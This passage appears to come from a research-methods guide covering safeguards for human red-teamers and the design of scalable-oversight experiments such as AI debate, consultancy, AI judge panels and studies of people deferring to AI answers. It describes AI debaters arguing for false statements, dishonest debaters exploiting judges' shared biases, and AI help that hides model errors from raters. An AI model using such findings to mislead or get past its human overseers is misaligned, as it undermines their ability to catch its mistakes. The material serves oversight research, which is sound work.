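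Nobody does grade 3 work on consecutive days, and every grade 2 or 3 session is paired with a grade 1 session on the same day. If two testers refuse the grade 3 topic, they do grade 1 work for the same pay. Testing on self-harm and violence then falls from 30 hours to 24, and the lead reports 24 hours.

A session ends when the tester's distress reaches 70 out of 100 or rises 30 points above its starting level. Testers can also stop at any rating, and everyone receives full pay. After a stopped session, the tester does only grade 1 work until they rate their distress again the next morning. If that rating is still 20 points above their rating on the training day, they stay on grade 1 work and the lead offers them a counselling session. These thresholds are guesses, and a small pilot would show whether they end almost every session or none.

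The budget assumes pay of $30 an hour and a counsellor's fee of $150 an hour, but local prices could be very different.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 150 hours | $4,500 |
| A 15-minute paid break after each session | 50 hours | $1,500 |
| Training, three hours each | 30 hours | $900 |
| Peer discussion, two hours each | 20 hours | $600 |
| Counsellor's fees | 20 hours | $3,000 |
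| Testers' pay during counselling | 20 hours | $600 |
| Total | | $11,100 |

Half of the counselling hours are for the two weeks of testing and half for the three months afterwards. The safeguards cost $6,600, more than the testing itself. Counselling accounts for over half of that, but a lead with less money would do better to reduce testing hours than to cut counselling, because peer discussion can't replace a clinician for someone who is seriously unwell.

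### What safeguards do to the data

Screening may remove the people who are best at recognising a harm. In the Korean study, participants who were more sensitive to bias tended to make more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49). That correlation comes from an exploratory analysis of only 20 people, and Kim and colleagues screened for signs of trauma, which is not the same as sensitivity to bias. The possibility is still a reason to offer excluded people a paid advisory role, such as explaining which stereotypes to test for, and to report how many people the screening removed.

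Breaks can change ratings, because a tester who has just rested may find a reply more shocking than a tester who has read similar replies for an hour. The rested tester's reaction is probably closer to an ordinary user's, but the bigger danger is an unfair comparison between models. If everyone tests one model before the break and another after it, the second may look more harmful only because the testers had just rested. Randomising the order of the models prevents this. The lead can also repeat a few mild, already-rated conversations in later sessions to check whether testers' standards have drifted.

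Warnings and questions about distress may also draw participants' attention to harm and so raise their harm ratings. Giving everyone the same warning, and asking about distress only after they have rated a reply, should limit this effect.

The stopping rule is most likely to end a session when the model is producing its most harmful output, so discarding unfinished sessions will make the model look safer than it is. Researchers should keep the harmful output from those sessions and report how many ended early.

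### Secrecy agreements

Much of this support depends on red-teamers being able to talk about their work. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that exposing a little-known jailbreak could help people misuse a model. But a red-teamer can say "I spent the morning pretending to want to hurt someone" without revealing how the attack worked.

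Pendse and colleagues think existing confidentiality agreements may already leave people free to discuss their feelings, and they suggest support groups with members from different companies. A contractor who isn't sure what an agreement covers will probably stay silent, since they could lose the next contract if they make a mistake. The agreement should therefore state that testers may describe the kind of material and its effect on them to family, friends and other red-teamers. It can still forbid them to share prompts, techniques and unreleased features. Testers could give more detail to a counsellor who has agreed to confidentiality.

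### Automation as protection

Developers often present automated red-teaming as a way to reduce the burden on people. Ahmad and colleagues say that improving automated methods can minimise "the time spent reviewing undesirable content". Software that writes the attacks also spares people from playing a malicious user.

People still have to review outputs, and software can produce many of them. If automated attackers elicited 3,000 harmful replies, someone who checked one in ten would read 300, far more than anyone in the Korean study elicited in a session.

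Automation may also make the work left to people worse. Pendse and colleagues expect human red-teamers to get the material that automated systems handle badly because it is rare in the systems' training data, and this material could be more extreme than what people see now. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* adds that automation may make the remaining workers less visible and divert money from their care.

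In Deng and colleagues' study, software rewrote prompts automatically, but all 11 participants kept editing them by hand. Those who made more edits had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79). With so few people this is only suggestive, but it gives developers a reason to keep people closely involved.

Automation protects people only if it reduces the harmful material each person writes and reads. A developer can check this by comparing hours of exposure per person before and after introducing automation. A fall in total hours could mean that fewer people now do all of the worst work.

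### What OpenAI and Prolific say they provide

Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, acknowledge that red-teaming can harm people psychologically, especially members of marginalised groups. They call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial". They don't state what support OpenAI's red-teamers received, how many used it, or whether it continued after a project ended, so outsiders can't verify what OpenAI did about the risk.

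The research platform Prolific published more detail about the same year. In *Balancing participant wellbeing as AI research evolves*, the company said it was introducing explicit opt-ins for sensitive studies, more frequent well-being checks, higher pay guidelines for difficult tasks and specialised support. It mentioned limits on exposure only as a possible future improvement.

Prolific also measured well-being on a standard questionnaire scored from 7 to 35. In August 2024, the average was 23.64 for its general participants and 22.93 for people in sensitive studies. The gap is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Prolific took the stable scores as a sign that its protective measures were working.

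The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Prolific did not compare people with and without the safeguards, and anyone who had left the platform because of distressing work would be missing. Between December 2023 and August 2024, the number of UK participants in the sample rose from 125 to 265 and the number of US participants fell from 375 to 238, so the two averages describe rather different groups. "Sensitive" studies also include work other than red-teaming. The scores are evidence against severe, widespread harm among current participants, but they don't measure how red-teamers feel after writing abuse for an hour.

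## Designing an experiment in which people judge AI answers

Oversight experiments rarely expose participants to distressing material, but they are harder to design than red-teaming exercises because participants have to stand in for the people who will oversee future AI systems. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work on this problem at OpenAI in late 2019, when they looked for ways a non-expert evaluator could get correct answers from experts.

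To imitate that situation, a researcher has to create a gap in knowledge between the judge and the AI. The judge must know too little to answer reliably alone, the AI must have enough information to help or mislead the judge, and the researcher must know the right answer. Judges don't need the AI if the gap is too small, but the researcher may not be able to tell who was right if it is too large.

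### Three ways to create a gap

Hiding a story from the judge, as Michael and colleagues did, is cheap, works with anyone who can read, and almost guarantees that the judge doesn't know the answer. But the judge would understand the story if allowed to read it, whereas a future overseer might have every relevant document and still not understand them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. They infer that some of the benefit comes from debaters fetching evidence rather than from judges getting better at checking an argument. Judges in these experiments can also rely on verified quotations, but someone judging a dispute over a new scientific theory would have no such guarantee.

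Recruiting judges who don't know the subject comes closer to reproducing a gap in understanding. A person with no training in biology may read every word of an argument about proteins and still be unable to check it. However, the people who oversee very capable systems will probably be specialists, with habits of checking evidence that lay judges lack. Lay judges also differ a lot in what they know. Because they can look things up, researchers usually forbid outside sources, which any real overseer would be able to use.

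The researcher can also have stronger AI models argue before a weaker one. Changing the judge varies the gap between debaters and judge, and the stronger models may be better at many things at once, such as reasoning, factual recall and persuasion. However, a model that scores lower on general benchmarks may still know the answer to the question being debated. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was a weaker judge, yet it chose the right answer about 85% of the time before reading any debate.

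A hidden text is the best choice for a first test of a new method, because the researcher can easily control the gap. Good results there don't show that the method would help people with a subject they can't understand, so the researcher should repeat the test with non-experts before making any claim about overseeing advanced AI.

### Lessons from earlier experiments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw quotations the writers picked out, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Workers were most accurate with the story and quotations, and least accurate with the story alone. Adding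 the arguments brought no clear benefit.

Without the middle condition, the researchers would have compared only the full package with the story alone, and they would have credited debate with an improvement that came from the quotations.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in a misleading one. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% and abstained the rest of the time. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But there was little room for improvement, because the researchers had kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, and these people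 could get most answers from the quotations and a few minutes with the story.

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people and left two of them out of the results because they performed too well without help. Five people answered difficult exam questions, and the other five answered questions about stories under a five-minute limit. Each person answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. The person excluded from each group did far better unaided than the other four and also beat the chatbot.

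| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or careful readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Dropping the two people is defensible, since a person who knows more than the chatbot can't represent someone who knows less, but it affects the result. With them included, people alone would have averaged about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them made it harder to notice cases where the chatbot doesn't help. A safer method is to test everyone on separate questions first and exclude anyone who scores above a limit set in advance.

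The order of the two halves matters too. Bowman and colleagues put the chatbot's half first so that any practice would help people when they later worked alone, making the chatbot's benefit look smaller. Fatigue would have the opposite effect, because people were more tired by the second half. Starting half the participants with the chatbot and half without it would have balanced out both effects.

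The following year, Michael and colleagues found an advantage for debate, using debaters recruited from New York University's debate team. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. A study with weak debaters may therefore find no benefit even if debate would work well with better ones. That could explain why the comparison between debate and consultancy showed no difference when GPT-4 did the arguing.

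In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues then worked on making AI debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several speeches and using the most convincing. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion. Letting judges speak between rounds made little difference. The 28-point gain can't all be due to the exchange of arguments, because judges who answered without a debate also had no evidence from the story.

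A group at New York University then tried to replace the hidden story with a real gap in understanding. In each of two pilots, five people who couldn't program judged what a piece of code would produce. Each person took part in two debates and two consultancies. The group abandoned the project in that form, mainly because the AI models argued badly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on both sides of the hard ones. Judges did so well with a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, that debate had little deception to correct. Before recruiting judges, a researcher should therefore check that the AI can defend a false answer well enough to fool someone.

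### Choices to make before recruiting

#### Questions and comparison groups

The false answer has to be tempting. If most people can dismiss it at a glance, every method of oversight will appear to work. Screening the questions with outside readers, as in Michael and colleagues' study, guards against this. An expert should also check the answer key, because a judge who chooses the correct answer will be marked wrong if the key is wrong. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements from reliable sources but did not have domain experts verify them.

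A good experiment needs several comparisons. Having people answer alone shows how far they fall short without help, and having the AI answer alone shows whether the people add anything. A group that gets evidence without arguments, as in Parrish and colleagues' work, shows whether the arguments matter. A consultancy group, in which one AI argues unopposed, shows whether an opponent helps. Few researchers can run all four, and for a study of debate, the consultancy and evidence-only groups are probably the most useful.

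#### How often the adviser is wrong

In consultancy, the adviser is usually right half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%, and any higher score reflects some ability to tell good advice from bad. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the same judge scores 80% without telling good advice from bad.

Elasky and colleagues object that requiring an adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't choose can make consultancy artificially weak. In their experiments, the AI argues for its own answer, and a critic is free to agree or disagree. This is closer to how people use AI, but it makes the judge's overall accuracy depend heavily on how often the AI is right. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong advice solves this problem with either method.

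#### Order and time

A debater who always speaks second can reply to the other's latest speech, which may be an unfair advantage. Having both write at the same time prevents this, but one speech still has to appear first on the page. Carro and colleagues had AI judges read each debate in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. People may be less sensitive to order, but swapping the speeches for half the judges is an easy precaution.

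A time limit keeps judges from working out the answer for themselves, but it also makes the study measure judgment under time pressure, and people may not oversee important AI decisions that way. In Parrish and colleagues' pilots, changing the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference, and most workers in the main study finished early. It is better to hide the source text from judges, which keeps them less informed than the AI without rushing them.

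#### Incentives

Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 a question plus $0.40 for each correct answer, hoping that the large bonus would discourage guessing. A worker who was right 65% of the time and took 90 seconds a question would earn $16.40 an hour. But there were only two possible answers, so a worker who guessed every 30 seconds would average $0.35 a question, or $42 an hour. The researchers included trick questions to catch people who weren't paying attention, and any similar scheme needs them.

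Payment can also encourage judges to admit that they don't know. Suppose a judge gains 1 point for a right answer, loses L points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. Answering is worthwhile only if the judge's chance of being right, p, satisfies

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1.5 points for a wrong answer makes it worth answering at 60% confidence or more, and a penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%. Parrish and colleagues made this change in their second experiment. Among judges who saw both rounds of arguments, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A study meant to inform high-stakes decisions should let judges abstain, since a real overseer could ask for more evidence.

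#### Beliefs that judges already hold

A judge who ends with the right answer may have known it all along. To check for this, researchers can ask a separate group to answer without help, or ask each judge before and after receiving help. Asking each judge twice is more precise because it compares people with themselves, and it also shows whether a method corrects mistakes or creates them. But some people change their answers simply because they are asked again. A group that answers twice and reads something neutral in between would show how often this happens.

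#### One question or many

Asking each person more questions is cheaper than recruiting more people, but the extra answers carry less information than the same number from new people. Suppose 20 judges answer 20 questions each. If their 400 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 5 percentage points. If answers from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 answers carry only as much information as about 138 independent answers, and the margin grows to about 8 points.

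People also learn as they go. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between workers' first ten tasks and their last ten. Someone who has judged fifty debates knows that one side is always wrong and may have learned how that side tends to write. Giving each person only one debate avoids this but requires many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% accuracy in one group and 60% in another, a researcher needs about 385 judges in each group.

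### A 2026 experiment with 507 people

Carro and colleagues gave each person one debate to judge. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Each false statement fitted a broader false belief, such as the belief that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another argued for the false one, over three rounds with a limit of 100 words a turn.

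The judges, recruited through Prolific, first said which broad belief they held. They then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of people with true and false broad beliefs, so they sometimes removed surplus responses at random. They also removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507.

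The results by group cover only 493 people. The paper gives the sizes of three groups, and its percentages imply that the other two had 127 and 105 people. The numbers of people who changed their minds can also be calculated from the percentages.

| What judges did | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
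| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The gain among the 92 people who only read a debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests), but how those people changed their minds is better evidence than the size of the gain. About 35% of those who were wrong at first switched to the right answer, while only 11% of those who were right switched away. In consultancy, the two rates were about equal, at 41% and 44%, which is what would happen if many judges simply followed the advice.

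Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

#### How precise the result is

The approximate 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy after the debate is

0.576 ± 1.96 × √(0.576 × 0.424 / 92) = 0.576 ± 0.101

The range is therefore 47.5% to 67.7%. This includes 50%, so based on this group alone, debate may have raised judges' accuracy only from below chance to about chance. The evidence that they improved is stronger, because each judge answered both times. The corresponding interval for the 16-point gain is about 7 to 26 points.

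The two discussion groups provide a check, because they also read a debate and answered again before the discussion began. Their gains were smaller, at 11 and 4 points, and neither was significant after adjustment. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points with a rough interval of 5 to 16. The interval for combined accuracy after debate is about 53% to 64%, which is above chance. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect than the published 16, which comes from the group that started lowest.

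Among the 92 judges, those who began with the false broad belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, but most of them still chose the false statement after reading a good case against it.

#### Debate compared with consultancy

The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker than the separate results suggest. Accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but with groups of 92 and 80, the interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24. The gains in accuracy are stronger evidence for debate. They were about 19 points larger in the debate group, with an interval of roughly 2 to 36 before any adjustment for multiple tests.

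Carro and colleagues' debate and consultancy groups also differed in ways unrelated to having an opponent. Debate judges could read up to 600 words of argument and consultancy judges at most 300, whereas Michael and colleagues had kept these amounts equal. Consultancy judges asked questions during the session, but debate judges read a finished transcript. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, which might have affected how carefully people worked. No group read evidence without arguments, so debate may have helped partly by supplying facts.

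The debaters' instructions could have made the truth easier to spot. Each debater had to keep to the broad belief behind its statement, so one had to argue about 1970s aviation policy as though supersonic aircraft had never flown. Anyone who remembered Concorde would have found that hard to accept. A dishonest AI free to choose its own lies would probably pick less obvious ones.

#### Whether the correction spreads

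In one condition, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a different statement on the same subject after the debate. Judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original statement before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the adjusted test against chance was not significant (p = 1.0).

They also argue that the result is almost identical to the 57.6% in the ordinary debate group. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups is −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the results are compatible with a substantial loss of accuracy on related questions. The experiment does not establish whether people learned anything more general than the answer to one question.

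### Whether AI models can replace human judges

AI judges are cheap and can evaluate thousands of debates overnight. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Elasky and colleagues describe debate's advantage over consultancy as smaller in that study than in the hidden-story experiments. When the judge could see all the information, debate was often little better than letting the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

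Carro and colleagues tested eight AI judges on the same debates that people read. The table shows how the AI judges performed before the researchers tried to give them particular beliefs.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
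| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they were poor substitutes for people who started near 50% accuracy. The three small models became less accurate, largely because of a bias towards whichever argument came first.

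To make the models more like uninformed people, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false broad belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, while people who really held a false belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The instructions may explain much of this difference. They told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate provided strong reasons, and Carro and colleagues accept that a model could interpret these as conflicting. Other models given the same instructions behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. A study that used only one AI judge could therefore have reached very different conclusions about how debate affects people with false beliefs, depending on the model.

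Elasky and colleagues partly explain when debate helps AI judges. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems, and debate led to better judgments than consultancy for three of the pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. The researchers say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single criticism provided most of the benefit.

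In a pilot, researchers can measure whether the AI critic has more knowledge than the human judges, and then ask the judges how they checked its claims. If the critic has no more knowledge than the judges, or if none of them check its claims, the main experiment is unlikely to show a benefit.

AI judges are useful for finding confusing questions, comparing many versions of a debate and discarding those that fail badly, but they can't show how people will behave. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael concludes that models aren't very good at judging or debating, and that making debate work will probably take many people and a lot of feedback. Models have improved since then, but a better model may know more of the answers in advance, which would make it an even worse substitute for an overseer who doesn't know them.

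### Panels of judges

Several judges can outperform one if they make different mistakes. If three judges decide independently and each has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers cases where all three judges are right, and the second covers cases where exactly two are. The majority is right 64.8% of the time when p = 0.6 and 35.2% of the time when p = 0.4. Voting therefore raises accuracy if each judge is right more than half the time and lowers it if each is right less than half the time. Larger panels strengthen both effects. With seven independent judges, the majority is right about 71% of the time when p = 0.6 and about 29% when p = 0.4.

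Average accuracy can hide this danger. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, where the false answer is especially persuasive. Each judge averages 60%. A panel of three deciding by majority vote would be right on 97.2% of the easier questions but only 21.6% of the deceptive ones, for an average of 59.4%. A panel of seven would average about 56%. Adding judges makes the result worse because the same questions tend to mislead them.

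Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine a similar risk in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise the paper's argument, systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and more diverse juries might reduce that risk. Adding judges who share the same bias would not help.

#### Voting and discussion among people

Carro and colleagues also studied voting, using 216 people who had already read debates in the other conditions. They put these people into 72 groups of three, whose members had all seen the same debate. With ordinary majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains had an adjusted p-value of 0.028.

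These figures combine the effects of debate and voting. Individual judges in the three groups that supplied these people were right about 58.6% of the time after a debate. For three independent judges with that accuracy, the formula gives a majority accuracy of 62.8%, very close to the 62.5% the researchers found. Voting therefore seems to have added about four points, with most of the improvement coming from the debate. The advantage of weighting by confidence is even less certain, since 65.3% and 62.5% of 72 groups differ by only two groups.

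Panels also reduce precision. The 216 judgments became 72 group decisions, and the margin of error for the 65.3% figure is about 11 points either way.

In the discussion condition, two to four people talked the debate over in an online chat with a coordinator for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from about 66 to 71. Researchers who plan to use a panel should therefore collect independent votes first, because discussion can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

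#### Panels of AI models

The AI panels show how discussion can make judging worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required agreement, minority judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the panel size from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

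After discussion, the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from several models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model fell slightly. The mixed panels also had varied demographic descriptions in their instructions, so it isn't clear whether the different models or the different descriptions caused the improvement.

The members of a human panel should differ in what they know and in the mistakes they are likely to make. Three biologists may share a mistaken assumption that a statistician would question. A pilot can check for shared mistakes by counting how often two judges are wrong on the same question and comparing that with what would be expected by chance. The hardest test, which even a varied panel has not yet faced, is a debater who can look for falsehoods that most of the judges would believe. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters their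 statements, so the debaters could not do this.

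## Checking whether participants' judgements can be relied on

Even a well-designed oversight experiment can produce judgements that are less reliable than they look. A judge who accepts everything an AI suggests will look accurate if the AI is usually right, and a participant who copies answers from a chatbot can still pass an attention check. In red-teaming data, raters often disagree about what is harmful, and a few people may have made most of the attacks.

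### Accepting the AI's answer

Deference means accepting the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for it in transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people who could question a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The gap was wider in a repeat with a stronger model (3.6 and 5.8). If questioning the chatbot had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

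Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Alone, this person would score 55%. If they accepted the chatbot's answers instead of guessing, and the chatbot was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 74% without checking anything. The 40% is invented, but these scores are close to the real ones (57% for people alone and 75% with the chatbot). With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the same person would score 97%, only two points more than the chatbot alone.

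The reanalysis doesn't prove that people deferred to the chatbot, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. On the questions about stories, which nobody could have known in advance, the length of the conversation made no difference, yet people with the chatbot still did well.

#### Two experiments on deference

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using two-option questions whose answers few participants would know. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was usually, but not always, right.

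In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions before and after questioning a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the chatbot's original answer. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. It seemed to help when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, which is when oversight is most needed, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

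Participants gave the right answer 72 times when the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably wouldn't work against a model that is good at deceiving people.

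The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. Participants estimated the probability of each answer at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

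The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even on questions where GPT-4 was wrong. The same happened among the 39 people in a second wave, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, quotes participants' explanations. One had found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another couldn't settle a legal question and chose the AI's answer because the AI was usually right. The research lists may not have been good enough to prevent this. Experts who examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the items were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

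#### Whether this was confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Finding no evidence against an answer is a good reason to trust it more if a search would probably have revealed a mistake. But people who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers, so something misled these participants.

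The cause may have been the legal and medical sources rather than bias. Lay people may have found them too hard to use, or the sources may have pointed towards the same wrong answer that GPT-4 gave. Everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The result also rests on only 12 of the 48 questions, the ones GPT-4 got wrong. The 106 participants made about 1,270 judgements on them, but a different 12 questions might have produced a different result.

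Ten other freelancers researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as people who had help, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two did better than all 106 people in the main groups. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points among these ten, compared with only 4 to 6 points in the main groups. Deference to the AI would produce that narrower spread, since people who accepted every answer would all score 75%. However, the researchers did not assign the ten at random, and a group this small is weak evidence.

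The simplest check is whether participants scored higher than they would have by always accepting the AI's answer. Researchers can also ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, as Carro and colleagues did with their consultant, and compare how often they switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. To test for confirmation bias, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to do their research before seeing the AI's answer and half to do it afterwards.

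Recchia and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to stronger methods, such as debates over several rounds, or to expert judges.

### Help that hides the AI's errors

AI help can leave people's overall accuracy almost unchanged while making them much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. For each item, the researchers collected at least three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of AI help, then took the most common answer in each condition.

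One kind of help, called Top-N, showed raters up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, and raters couldn't see which one the model preferred. Overall, this help barely changed the accuracy of the raters' combined answers, which were right on 62.5% of items without it and 61.7% with it, but the results were very different when the items were split by whether Sonnet itself was right.

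Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items. On those items, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with help. On the rest, it fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it.

| For every 1,000 items | Raters right without help | Raters right with Top-N | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 items that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| 653 items that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| All 1,000 items | 625 | 617 | −8 |

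The 48 extra right answers are of little use for oversight, because Sonnet had already got those items right. The 56 lost right answers were corrections of Sonnet's mistakes that nobody else would have made. If a perfect referee chose the right answer whenever either the raters or Sonnet had it, combined accuracy would be 78.0% with unaided raters but only about 72.4% with Top-N.

In the other method, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but raters' accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Researchers who reported only overall accuracy would probably call the method a success. In one set of tasks, unaided raters correctly refused 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for a household robot. That rate fell to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

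Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies between 23 July and 22 August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random, so the groups could have differed in skill or effort. They also identified model errors from the model's answers in separate testing, not from the suggestions raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web during that testing but not when helping raters. On one of those sets, raters' accuracy was 26 points lower with Top-N, perhaps because the suggestions were poor.

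The fall in corrections is still a serious warning, since it appeared with both methods and both models. Some details suggest how it could happen. On the deception items, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so they can't have been knowingly following it. The reason given for the wrong answer may have convinced them. With the other method, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions in one set of tasks, and raters mostly reviewed its work.

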